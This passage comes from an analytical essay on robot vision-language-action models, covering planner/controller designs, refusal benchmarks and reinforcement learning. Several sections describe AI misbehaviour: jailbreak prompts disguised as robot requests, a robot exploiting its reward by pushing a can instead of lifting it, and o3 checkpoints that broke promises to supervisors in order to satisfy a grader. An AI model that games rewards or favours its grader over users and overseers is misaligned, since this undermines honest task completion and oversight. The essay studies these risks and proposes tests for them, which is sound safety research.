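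*VLA-OS* (2025), an independent comparison by Gao, Liu and colleagues, also favors a separate planner. It compared policies that only output actions, single networks that also plan, and systems with a separate planning model. The separate planner generally did as well as the alternatives or better, but made training and operation slower. Visual plans generally worked better than plans in words. If that holds for larger systems, developers may have a reason to replace the readable command with something harder for people to follow.

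#### Reasoning and size in the planner

The planner did better when it reasoned before giving a command. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning raised success from 48.7% to 58.2% on long tasks and from 58.5% to 75.2% on reasoning tasks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about five points on long tasks and less than one on reasoning tasks.

The planner's size mattered much less. With reasoning turned on, Flash-Lite did about as well as Flash and the still larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest Qwen planner, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 76.0% of trials, and the largest, with 32 billion, in 73.3%. Small differences in these tests don't mean much, since Hu and colleagues list what appears to be the same standard system at 52.4% on long tasks in most of their results and at 58.2% in one.

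They suggest that current benchmarks don't require more knowledge than a small model has. A larger planner might help a robot use an unfamiliar coffee machine, for instance. This also limits what the result means for safety, since judging whether a request is dangerous may take more knowledge than sorting fruit.

The planner also did better when it was given information about what the controller could do. The team ran the system ten times on a task and had a VLM summarize in a few lines which commands had worked. With this summary, success rose from 52.4% to 60.0% on long tasks and from 72.6% to 80.3% on reasoning tasks. SayCan's value functions gave its planner the same kind of information in numerical form. An operator can read the text summary and could correct a wrong line.

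#### Narrow training in the controller

The choice of controller made a bigger difference. Hu and colleagues tested versions of DeepMind's On-Device VLA model with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They further trained one copy of the smaller model on demonstrations from the simulator they used for testing.

| Controller | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
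| 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| 1 billion, with extra training in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |

The copy trained in the test environment did worst. Hu and colleagues think this training made it less responsive to commands worded slightly differently from those in the demonstrations. A planner's commands rarely match that wording exactly. In the grocery scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 73.3% of trials, while a copy trained further on a single instruction succeeded in 32.0%.

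This fits what Jiang and colleagues found with policies fine-tuned on a few grocery tasks. It also suggests that their result is due more to the fine-tuning than to VLA models in general, because $\pi_{0.5}$ followed commands in similar scenes fairly well here. The two tests differ in other ways, though, so the comparison is loose.

The result matters for systems like the one at Mercedes-Benz. A robot that sorts the same brackets all day may not need to follow many different commands, so a few weeks of training on that task can be sensible. But an operator should test whether the trained model still responds to unusual commands, such as putting a damaged bracket aside, before relying on them. The same caution applies to On-Device 2, which according to Parada can learn to control a new kind of robot from fewer than 200 examples.

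Hu and colleagues tested whether better controllers would eventually make the planner unnecessary by replacing the VLA model with a scripted controller that could carry out almost any short command perfectly. The full system then succeeded about 95% of the time on difficult long tasks, while some simpler versions almost always failed. They conclude that planning will remain important as controllers improve. The test somewhat exaggerates that importance, because the script did nothing unless it recognized particular verbs and nouns in the command. A future VLA model would probably make some sense of a badly worded command. It might also learn to do longer tasks by itself, which the script could not.

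### Who can refuse

A planner also lets the robot refuse a request. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the smaller VLA model, lists "Robot actions as numerical values" as its only output. The card presents this as a safety advantage because the model cannot write harmful text, but it also cannot refuse in words, ask what the user meant or warn that a container holds bleach. At most, the robot could stay still, and a bystander would not know whether this was a refusal or a fault like the freezing in OpenVLA's early versions.

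The card therefore recommends several layers of protection. An ER model should handle "high-level semantic safety", meaning dangers that depend on what objects are and what they are for. Conventional controllers should prevent collisions and limit force, and the robot's hardware should have its own safety mechanisms. In the London example, if the user asked it to pack a can of petrol, the ER model would be the one to object, because the VLA model would receive only a command to pick up a can.

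DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test an ER model in this role. The benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible for the robot, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are different from recognizing danger in a picture, since a model might correctly describe a pan as hot and still tell the controller to pick it up.

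Utomo notes that DeepMind's launch post gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refers readers to a separate safety report. The post does give results for two related tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting people within one meter.

| Model | Safety instructions | People within one meter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
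| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6, released in April 2026, did worse than both general models, although DeepMind had developed it for robots. ER 2 did better than both general models. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only after the person had left. But a 7% error rate in detecting people is too high for a robot that relies on that detection alone for safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, tells users not to use it for safety-critical applications, so the planner is not supposed to be the only safeguard against injury, even though it should supply semantic safety.

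People can also try to trick the planner. In November 2026, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful prompts disguised as ordinary requests to a robot. According to 凤凰网, ER 2 resisted 82% of them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Neither figure covers the controller, Gemini Robotics 2.5. If ER 2 accepts a disguised request, the VLA model below it receives commands that may each look harmless.

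The ability to write a refusal is weak protection by itself, because models that have it often don't use it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test by the group Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. The researchers asked for five hazardous tasks and ran 300 trials. They counted 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were split equally among models and tasks, that model refused that task in all 20 trials, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. The number of refusals doesn't show how often the robots completed the tasks.

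A separate planner can improve on this because developers can train and test it for refusals without changing the controller. They can also have another model examine each command the planner sends to the controller, much like the check on plans that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed for language agents. Neither measure helps if someone sends commands directly to the VLA model. If a developer installs On-Device 2 without a planner, the robot can act on a request but has no way to discuss it.

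### What happens between two commands

The commands again give people a readable record of what the robot is supposed to be doing. They are better evidence of this than a single network's written reasoning, because the controller has no other version of the request. But the record may not include the reasons. Hu and colleagues prompt the planner to think through the problem but output only the command, so a person would read "pick up the bottle" without learning why.

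Engineers can also replace the planner again, as they could in SayCan. DeepMind raised the success rate with a real robot from 48.6% to 60.0% by replacing ER 1.6 with ER 2. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 can direct any VLA model a developer connects to it. Replacing the controller is less predictable, since a new one may respond differently to the same commands. The planner no longer has to choose from a fixed list of skills. It can write any command, and what the robot does depends on the VLA model's training.

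While the robot carries out a command, people can inspect no more than they could with a VLA model alone. Hu and colleagues' eight-second timer allows 400 actions before the planner gives another command. If the command is "pick up the milk" and the arm moves toward the ketchup, the record of commands will still list the milk. The ER model may detect the mistake when it next checks the scene. In the meantime, Gemini Robotics 1.5 can generate short descriptions of its movements, but these descriptions come from the same network that moves the arm.

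More frequent checks would narrow this gap. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can watch video and plan while the robot is moving, so it doesn't have to wait for a command to end. But Utomo notes that the streaming version accepts only one image per second. A robot that makes 50 movements a second can knock a glass off the table between two images. Force limits and collision checks can react in time, but they can't detect whether the robot is holding the milk or the ketchup.

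## From copying demonstrations to being rewarded for success

A planner can detect that the robot has dropped the glass and order another attempt, but the controller will make that attempt the way it was trained to. Most VLA models learn their movements by copying demonstrations, and a growing number then go through reinforcement learning (RL). RL is most directly relevant to the fourth reassurance, that nobody trains the language model on task success.

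### Two objectives that can disagree

Imitation learning starts from a set $D$ of recorded observations $o$, instructions $\ell$ and actions $a$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)\big]$$

RL lets the policy produce complete attempts $\tau$ and maximizes the average reward $R$ they earn:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

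Suppose a robot has to move a can next to a pot, and every demonstrator picked the can up and set it down there. The robot could also push the can across the table. Let picking up succeed 60% of the time and pushing 90% (both numbers are invented), and let $p$ be the probability that the policy pushes. The imitation loss for each demonstration is $-\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0$. With a reward of 1 for success, the expected reward is

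$$J=0.6\,(1-p)+0.9\,p=0.6+0.3\,p$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Starting from the same network, imitation would eliminate pushing and RL would eliminate picking up. But if $p$ is exactly 0, the robot never tries a push, and RL has nothing to reinforce.

Imitation also trains the policy only in situations that demonstrators encountered, whereas RL trains it in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. A robot that freezes, as an early version of OpenVLA did, earns no reward, so RL would eliminate this behavior as long as some attempts got further.

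RL also tolerates small differences between actions better than imitation does. In *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a demonstrator who moved the gripper 1.0 cm to the left when 0.9 or 1.1 cm would have worked just as well. In a simulated task, imitation on a small dataset put almost all the probability on the recorded action. Subsequent RL training spread the probability over neighboring actions, and success rose. Because RL takes many attempts, Niu and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the predictions toward a bell curve around the preferred action.

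### SimpleVLA-RL: eight attempts and a yes or no

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) applied RL to OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. RL needs attempts that differ, but the official version of the model computes its movements directly and always gives the same output for the same input. They therefore first changed the model so that it produced action tokens again.

From each starting scene, the policy makes eight attempts. It generates a chunk of actions, the simulator carries them out, and the policy continues from the new image. At the end the simulator checks whether the robot completed the task. Success earns 1 and failure 0, with no partial credit for getting close. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

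$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures get −0.58. Every action token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A clumsy movement in a successful attempt therefore also becomes more likely, and only further attempts can show that it didn't help.

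For each token, let $\rho$ be its new probability divided by its old one. Training maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. If a successful action had a probability of 2%, raising it above 2.56% in the same update brings no further gain. The usual upper limit is 1.2, and Li and colleagues raised it so that rare actions could spread faster.

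They made two other changes to get more variety. They discarded groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all failed, because every advantage in such a group is zero. They also raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more common. In a choice between picking up and pushing, this would raise a 2% chance of pushing to 8%, and the chance of at least one push in eight attempts from 15% to 49%. Each of the three changes added roughly 10 to 15 points on LIBERO's Long suite. Li and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so once RL begins, nothing in the objective refers to the demonstrations.

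| Test | Imitation only | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks with two arms | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Real robot, four tasks, trained only in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |

The most impressive result is in the second row, where the model did better with one demonstration per task and RL than it had with 50 demonstrations and no RL. On the Long suite, RL raised success from 17.3% to 91.7%.

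RL still needed demonstrations, however. On five RoboTwin tasks, a model given no demonstrations of them succeeded 0% of the time both before and after RL. With 100 demonstrations per task, RL raised success from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised success from 28.2% to 50.4%. The demonstrations still determine which behaviors the robot tries often enough for RL to reinforce.

Li and colleagues trained all the model's weights, including those from Llama 2. Rewards for completed tasks therefore changed weights that came from the language model, which meets the test for having lost the fourth reassurance. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* cites work that avoids this by using RL to train a small policy that corrects the VLA model's movements, selects among movements it proposes, or chooses the noise from which flow matching starts. In the earlier example of the gripper and the cup, a policy that chooses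 the noise would learn which noise sends the gripper around the better side, and the VLM could stay unchanged.

#### The can that the robot pushed

The example of the can comes from RoboTwin. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it to the pot and put it down. After RL, the model pushed the can there instead. It also learned to push in a task that required putting one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut". They explain that grasping and pushing earn the same reward if the can ends up in the right place.

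RT-2 applied demonstrated motions to new objects and symbols. Here the robot replaced the demonstrated method with pushing, so the third reassurance, a fixed list of skills, fails more clearly than it did with RT-2. Pushing may have appeared in the 970,000 recordings OpenVLA was trained on earlier, since they covered many tasks, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the robot pushed. But an engineer who had watched all the demonstrations of this task would not have expected the robot to push.

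Whether pushing is a clever solution or an exploit depends on what people wanted. With a sealed can on a plastic table, it hardly matters whether the robot pushes or lifts. But pushing a full pan of soup might spill it, and the simulator would still return 1 if it checked only the pan's final position. The robot that flipped the red Lego brick also earned reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Demonstrations include some behavior that people want but never wrote down, such as lifting the pan, and RL can lose that behavior if it doesn't penalize departures from the demonstrations.

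#### What reward teaches about the instruction

Rewarding a robot for success doesn't necessarily teach it to follow instructions. In LIBERO-Object, a policy can earn full reward without using the instruction, so the RL model's 99.1% success rate there is no evidence that it would pick up the milk if asked to in the ketchup scene.

RL does offer a way to train this without new demonstrations, since a simulator can put a new request into an old scene and check the result. The difficulty is again that the model may rarely succeed before RL begins. If every scene had the success rates that Jiang and colleagues measured for requested groceries (11.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 0.5% for GR00T N1.7), a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 62% of the time for $\pi_{0.5}$ but only 4% for GR00T.

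Li and colleagues also trained on nine tasks from a suite and tested on the tenth. In LIBERO-Goal, further imitation on the nine tasks cut success on each of three held-out tasks to zero, while RL raised it by 5 to 15 points. In LIBERO-Object, RL raised success on picking up the salad dressing by 36.5 points. The held-out tasks were probably not entirely new, because the starting model seems to have learned from one demonstration of every task. The results are good evidence that RL damages other skills less than narrow imitation, and weaker evidence that it teaches new tasks.

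### $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$: learning from the robot's own work

A simulator can run thousands of attempts and check each one. A robot making coffee needs someone to judge the result and clean up. Physical Intelligence developed a method for this setting, RECAP, and describes it in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

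where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The best possible behavior is to succeed in as few steps as possible. At 50 steps a second, folding a shirt ten seconds faster earns 500 more.

A separate value function, built on a VLM with 670 million parameters, works from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, its prediction is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next $N$ steps:

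$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 2,000 more steps, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts 1,900. The advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50, so the robot is one second ahead of the earlier prediction. If the shirt slips and the new prediction is 2,100, the advantage is −150. These numbers are invented, and the real system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0. This method gives credit to particular moments of an attempt, which SimpleVLA-RL's single yes-or-no reward can't do.

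#### A verdict in the prompt

If an action's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the system adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". The model then learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, given these labels, rather than maximizing reward directly. When the robot is running, the system always uses the positive label.

Bayes' rule shows what this does in the example of the can. Let the recorded attempts contain 98% grasps and 2% pushes, and count every success as positive. Then

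$$\pi(\text{push}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.98\times0.6+0.02\times0.9}\approx 0.03$$

One round raises the share of pushes from 2% to 3%. Pushing would become as common as grasping after about ten rounds, if each were trained only on attempts from the round before. Physical Intelligence usually ran one or two rounds, kept the old demonstrations in the data, and restarted each time from the pretrained model to avoid drift. So RECAP probably stays much closer to human methods than SimpleVLA-RL does.

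Part of what makes the robot aim for success is thus a phrase that an operator can read and change. But the link between "positive" and particular movements is stored in the weights. The label also affects the VLM's weights, because the VLM learns to predict compressed action tokens after reading it, even though Physical Intelligence blocks gradients from the action expert.

#### Coffee, boxes and shirts

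The team first trained the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then added demonstrations for each task and let the robots practice. In some attempts, an expert took over to correct mistakes. The system always labels these corrections as positive.

On espresso making and folding varied laundry, the practice data more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

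Corrections can't account for all of this improvement. With T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without corrections, and successes per hour rose by half after two rounds. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often left it facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. RL can evidently teach a preference that copying had not, provided that people include it in the definition of success. The reward doesn't account for noise, or for how close the arm comes to a person's hand, except where raters consider them. It does reward speed at every step, so training would favor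 a faster and rougher way of working if the raters didn't object.

### Where newer systems get their reward

Kadam and Parsa write that RL from deployment has recently become practical at scale. They group RECAP with $\pi_{0.7}$, a later model that is given notes on the quality of each recorded episode, so it can also learn from failures.

Other researchers have adapted the kind of update that SimpleVLA-RL uses to models with an action expert. This is harder, because flow matching doesn't provide the probability of an action, which the ratio $\rho$ requires. In Physical Intelligence's comparison on the same laundry data, such a method did much worse than RECAP. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that imitation trains the expert on every mixture of noise and action, while this form of RL trains it only at the few steps it uses to generate a movement.

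The source of the reward is changing as well. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that reward progress, as estimated by a value model or a model that predicts what will happen next, instead of final success. Niu and colleagues mention others in which a VLM generates the reward. Frequent rewards make learning faster, but the policy can also learn to exploit errors in them. If the model providing the reward counts a shirt as folded because it looks folded from above, training will favor that appearance whether or not the shirt is folded. RECAP has this weakness during an attempt, when its value function determines which actions count as good, though people still decide whether the attempt succeeded.

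*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation* also applies RL while the robot is in use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on a language model's weights staying fixed while the agent operates. If a robot keeps learning after deployment, its policy will differ from the one that was safety-tested beforehand.

### Better execution, a habit of finishing, or a drive for reward

RL selects actions by their outcomes, but the network it produces doesn't have to represent those outcomes. It may instead have acquired better habits. After RL, the robot that clears tables could have more skill at doing whatever people ask, a lasting tendency to finish clearing, or a drive to satisfy its grader.

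Better execution explains most of what Li and colleagues and Physical Intelligence report. The robots became faster and more reliable at tasks they could already do some of the time, and RL did not help with tasks at which they never succeeded. It is harder to rule out that the robots also gained a general tendency to complete tasks. A robot that retries until the shirt is folded gets more reward than one that gives up, and no reward in either system favored stopping when told to. Both teams measured success, which would rise with either better execution or a stronger tendency to finish.

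To seek reward, a network would have to represent its grader, and the inputs to SimpleVLA-RL's policy contain no information about the simulator's check. The label in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ is closer to such information, but the model only has to learn which movements follow the word "positive", not who assigned the label. Reward-seeking is therefore unlikely in these two policies.

#### Two results on text models

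*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this drive in language models that write text and code. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about what the grader rewards. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

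| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed little, so the models did not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another.

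vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when trying the method on Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after RL. The o3 run was presumably much larger and more varied, which may explain the difference, but nobody has isolated the cause.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, also concerns text models. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during RL, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training includes 1,000 successful attempts spread evenly over 100 tasks. A trick that works in only one task can be reinforced at most ten times, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. In the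 toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough.

This applies to robots only with caveats. Training on varied tasks favors whatever is useful across them, which for a robot includes gripping firmly, checking whether the gripper is empty and reading the instruction. Redwood Research, which takes the threat seriously, considers it "far from certain" that motivations of this kind will arise. In a robot policy, knowledge about graders would also have to influence movement, and robot training can cut that connection, as it apparently did in OpenVLA. But developers now build VLA models on stronger VLMs, some of which may already have gone through RL, and train them on a wider range of tasks. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for video games, already combines RL with experience it generates itself.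 The risk is therefore greater for future generalist robots than for a robot trained to fold shirts.

### What to measure in a robot

Researchers can't use success rates to distinguish between the three possibilities. They would have to save versions of a VLA model from before and after RL and give them the same tests.

| Possible effect of RL | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
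| Better execution | Ask for different objects in the same scene | The robot does more of what people ask and still switches on request |
| Lasting tendency to finish | Cancel the task halfway, and put an obstacle in the way | The robot finishes anyway, finds a way around the obstacle, and does both more often than before RL |
| Drive for reward | Keep scene and instruction fixed, and change only what the model has learned about its grader | The robot's movements follow the grader's supposed preference |

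The second test needs a control, because a robot that carries on after a cancellation may never have learned what the words mean for its movements, as with $\pi_{0.5}$ and "do not". Researchers could first teach it to stop in other tasks and then check whether it also stops in the task for which it received the most reward.

For the third, they could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of the model would read documents stating that its grader counts the cups left on the table, and another copy would read that the grader checks whether the robot followed the instruction. Both copies would then be told to leave the cups. If only the first takes them away, the belief about the grader has changed the action. If neither does, the model may have no such drive, or what it reads in documents may not affect its movements. A second pair of documents about something harmless, such as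 which box holds fragile items, would show whether the method works on that model. Højmark and colleagues also validated their method on models whose targets they knew, and a robot deliberately trained to follow a signal from its grader could serve the same purpose.

Developers could also take a simpler measurement that doesn't depend on a theory of what the model believes. Companies that train robots as Physical Intelligence does already compute an advantage for every action. They could also record the force of each contact, the distance to the nearest person and whether the robot had just been told to stop, then calculate how these vary with the advantage. If rough contact tends to coincide with a positive advantage, it could spread in the way *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes, and developers would have a warning before they train the next version.

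## SIMA 2: one model that talks, reasons and acts

Google DeepMind has already combined most of these training methods in one agent, although the agent plays video games rather than controlling a robot. SIMA 2 learned from recordings of people and through RL on tasks that a program could check, and it writes out some of its reasoning. In a further experiment, it practiced tasks that another model made up. Google DeepMind's November 2025 announcement, *SIMA 2*, calls it an "interactive gaming companion". The SIMA Team's technical report, also cited here as *SIMA 2*, followed in December.

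SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. SIMA 1, from 2024, followed hundreds of short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in several 3D games. It had pretrained vision networks but learned language from scratch, so it knew only the words people had used to describe its training recordings. It could not produce text, so it could not answer a user's questions about what it was doing.

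### Keys and sentences in one stream

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family. It receives images of the game screen, the user's instruction, and a short history that includes its own earlier reasoning and replies. It gets no information about the game's internal state. It outputs text in a fixed format, which can contain private reasoning, a message to the user and a group of actions. The model chooses which of these to produce at each step. A conventional program turns the actions into key presses (96 keys are available), mouse clicks and small mouse movements.

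This design needs neither RT-2's special action tokens nor an action expert. It resembles the robot model of Hancock and colleagues, which wrote its movements as ordinary language. Games suit this approach because keys already have names and often known uses, while a language model has to learn from robot training what bin 143 of a gripper's position means.

SIMA 2 can still talk. In the space game No Man's Sky, a user asked it to find out what some egg-shaped objects were made of. It walked to one, read the text on the screen and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. It can ask what the user meant when a request is ambiguous, which the robot model On-Device 2 cannot do. It also follows instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English.

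In another example, a user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house colored like a ripe tomato. It wrote that this meant the red house down the street and then walked there. The SIMA Team takes this as a case of reasoning that changes behavior. That may be right, but the same network could have found the red house without writing anything. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the reasoning would have tested whether the written text affects where SIMA 2 goes, but the team reports no such edits.

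### From recorded play to reward

Most of the training data comes from people playing. In some recordings, one person played freely and described the actions afterward. In others, a "setter" watched the screen and gave live instructions to a "solver", who controlled the character. The SIMA Team prefers the second arrangement for linking words to actions because the instruction came before the action and influenced it, whereas a description written afterward might not match what the player had in mind.

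These recordings contain no reasoning or conversation with an assistant. To add both, the team selected a relatively small number of good examples and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write reasoning and dialogue to fit what was on the screen and what the player did. The team calls the result bridge data. Like the reasoning that Zawalski and colleagues added to robot recordings, it explains actions after they were taken. The team also mixed in data from Gemini's original training, as with RT-2, and found this crucial for keeping the model's other abilities.

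SIMA 2 was then trained with RL on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result. DeepMind's contractors explored the surroundings of randomly chosen states and suggested several things a player could do from each. The team found more tasks by running the checking programs on all the recorded play and pairing every success with a nearby earlier state. It dropped tasks that people could not finish in the time allowed. Commercial games rarely give access to their internal state, so many checks read text on the screen, such as a message that the player has picked up wood. SIMA 2 earned reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about the scene. Some tasks gave extra reward for following instructions closely.

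Training on several tasks from the same starting state matters for steerability. In LIBERO-Object, each scene had only one task, and robot policies learned to ignore the instruction. In SIMA 2's training, an agent that ignored the instruction would often have done the wrong task and earned no reward. SIMA 2 should therefore respond better to a changed request than the fine-tuned robot policies did, though the SIMA Team does not report a test that changes the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

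RL also makes it especially clear that the fourth reassurance is lost in SIMA 2. The network that earns reward for completing tasks is the same one that reasons and talks to the user, whereas a $\pi_{0.5}$-style robot model has an action expert that could in principle take most of the training.

### How well it plays

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games and research environments it had trained on, starting from states it had not seen. This held whether programs or human raters judged the tasks. It came close to experienced players under the same time limits, but some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat, which includes hunting. Catching a deer in the game Valheim, for instance, means creeping up from downwind and striking before it runs.

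Part of SIMA 2's gain over SIMA 1 may come from stopping once a task is done. The SIMA Team made its tests stricter after SIMA 1. Some now require the evidence of success to stay on the screen for several seconds, and others fail the agent if it performs too many actions after finishing. SIMA 1 scored lower under the new rules than under the old ones. SIMA 2 had an advantage because it had trained on examples of keeping still after a task. This ability has little to do with playing skill, but it is useful for an agent that takes instructions.

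The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never played: ASKA, which is about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, with 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. In each game, its success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed tasks from only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

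Each task type had 15 different starting worlds, and one success was presumably enough for the type to count, so SIMA 2's 26 out of 50 does not mean that it succeeded in half its attempts. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would have a $1-0.95^{15}\approx 54\%$ chance of at least one success in 15 tries. People new to these games also found them hard, succeeding in about 19% of their first attempts at a selection of the tasks in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA.

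### The comparison with untrained Gemini

The SIMA Team gave the program-checked tasks to ordinary Gemini models to find out whether gameplay training was necessary. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The team concludes that training on text and images does not produce competent action. That was fair for those models, though GPT-6 Astra has since controlled robot arms without task-specific training.

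The result is weak evidence about modular systems, because Gemini had to produce the key presses itself, whereas SayCan's language model only had to choose among skills. Gemini's low score shows that it was a poor controller, but not how well it would have planned if a good controller had carried out its plans.

*Lumine* (2025), by the ByteDance Seed team, describes a similar agent for the game Genshin Impact and includes a closer comparison. The team gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other general models ready-made functions, such as turning by some number of degrees, walking for some time and attacking, and even paused the game while the models generated their responses. All five did clearly worse on simple tasks than Lumine, which produced its own key presses in real time. But these functions are much more basic than SayCan's "find a sponge", because the planner still had to estimate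 from the image how far to turn and how long to walk.

With better controllers, a modular system can do far more than these results suggest. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a newer Gemini model a paragraph telling them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents wrote programs for Mineflayer, a public library that handles walking, digging and crafting. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. For hours the dragon kept returning to full health, until one agent worked out that crystals on tall pillars were healing it and that the agents could reach them by stacking dirt. The team then destroyed all ten crystals and killed the dragon. This is goal pursuit by any reasonable standard, and people can read both the paragraph that set the goal and the programs the agents wrote to achieve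 it.

Those agents had large advantages over SIMA 2. Mineflayer plans routes and reports every nearby block, even those behind solid rock. Their model was also about a year newer. The paper describes a single run, on the Easy setting. Faldor and colleagues say playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. Julian Togelius, a game AI researcher, is quoted calling this way of playing "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

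SIMA 2's results show that a model needs some gameplay training to play well from the screen, but not that planning and control have to be in the same network. To test that, DeepMind would have to pair the same Gemini model with separate controllers trained on the same recordings and compare its success rate with SIMA 2's.

### What the training cost Gemini

The SIMA Team measured catastrophic forgetting with three difficult tests: LiveCodeBench for programming, AIME for competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond for science. The table shows how much each score changed relative to the same Gemini model without gameplay training.

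| Test | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative losses. If the original model solved 50 of 100 mathematics problems, a 15.4% loss would mean that SIMA 2 solves about 42. The team does not give the original scores, so readers cannot tell from the table how many more questions SIMA 2 gets wrong.

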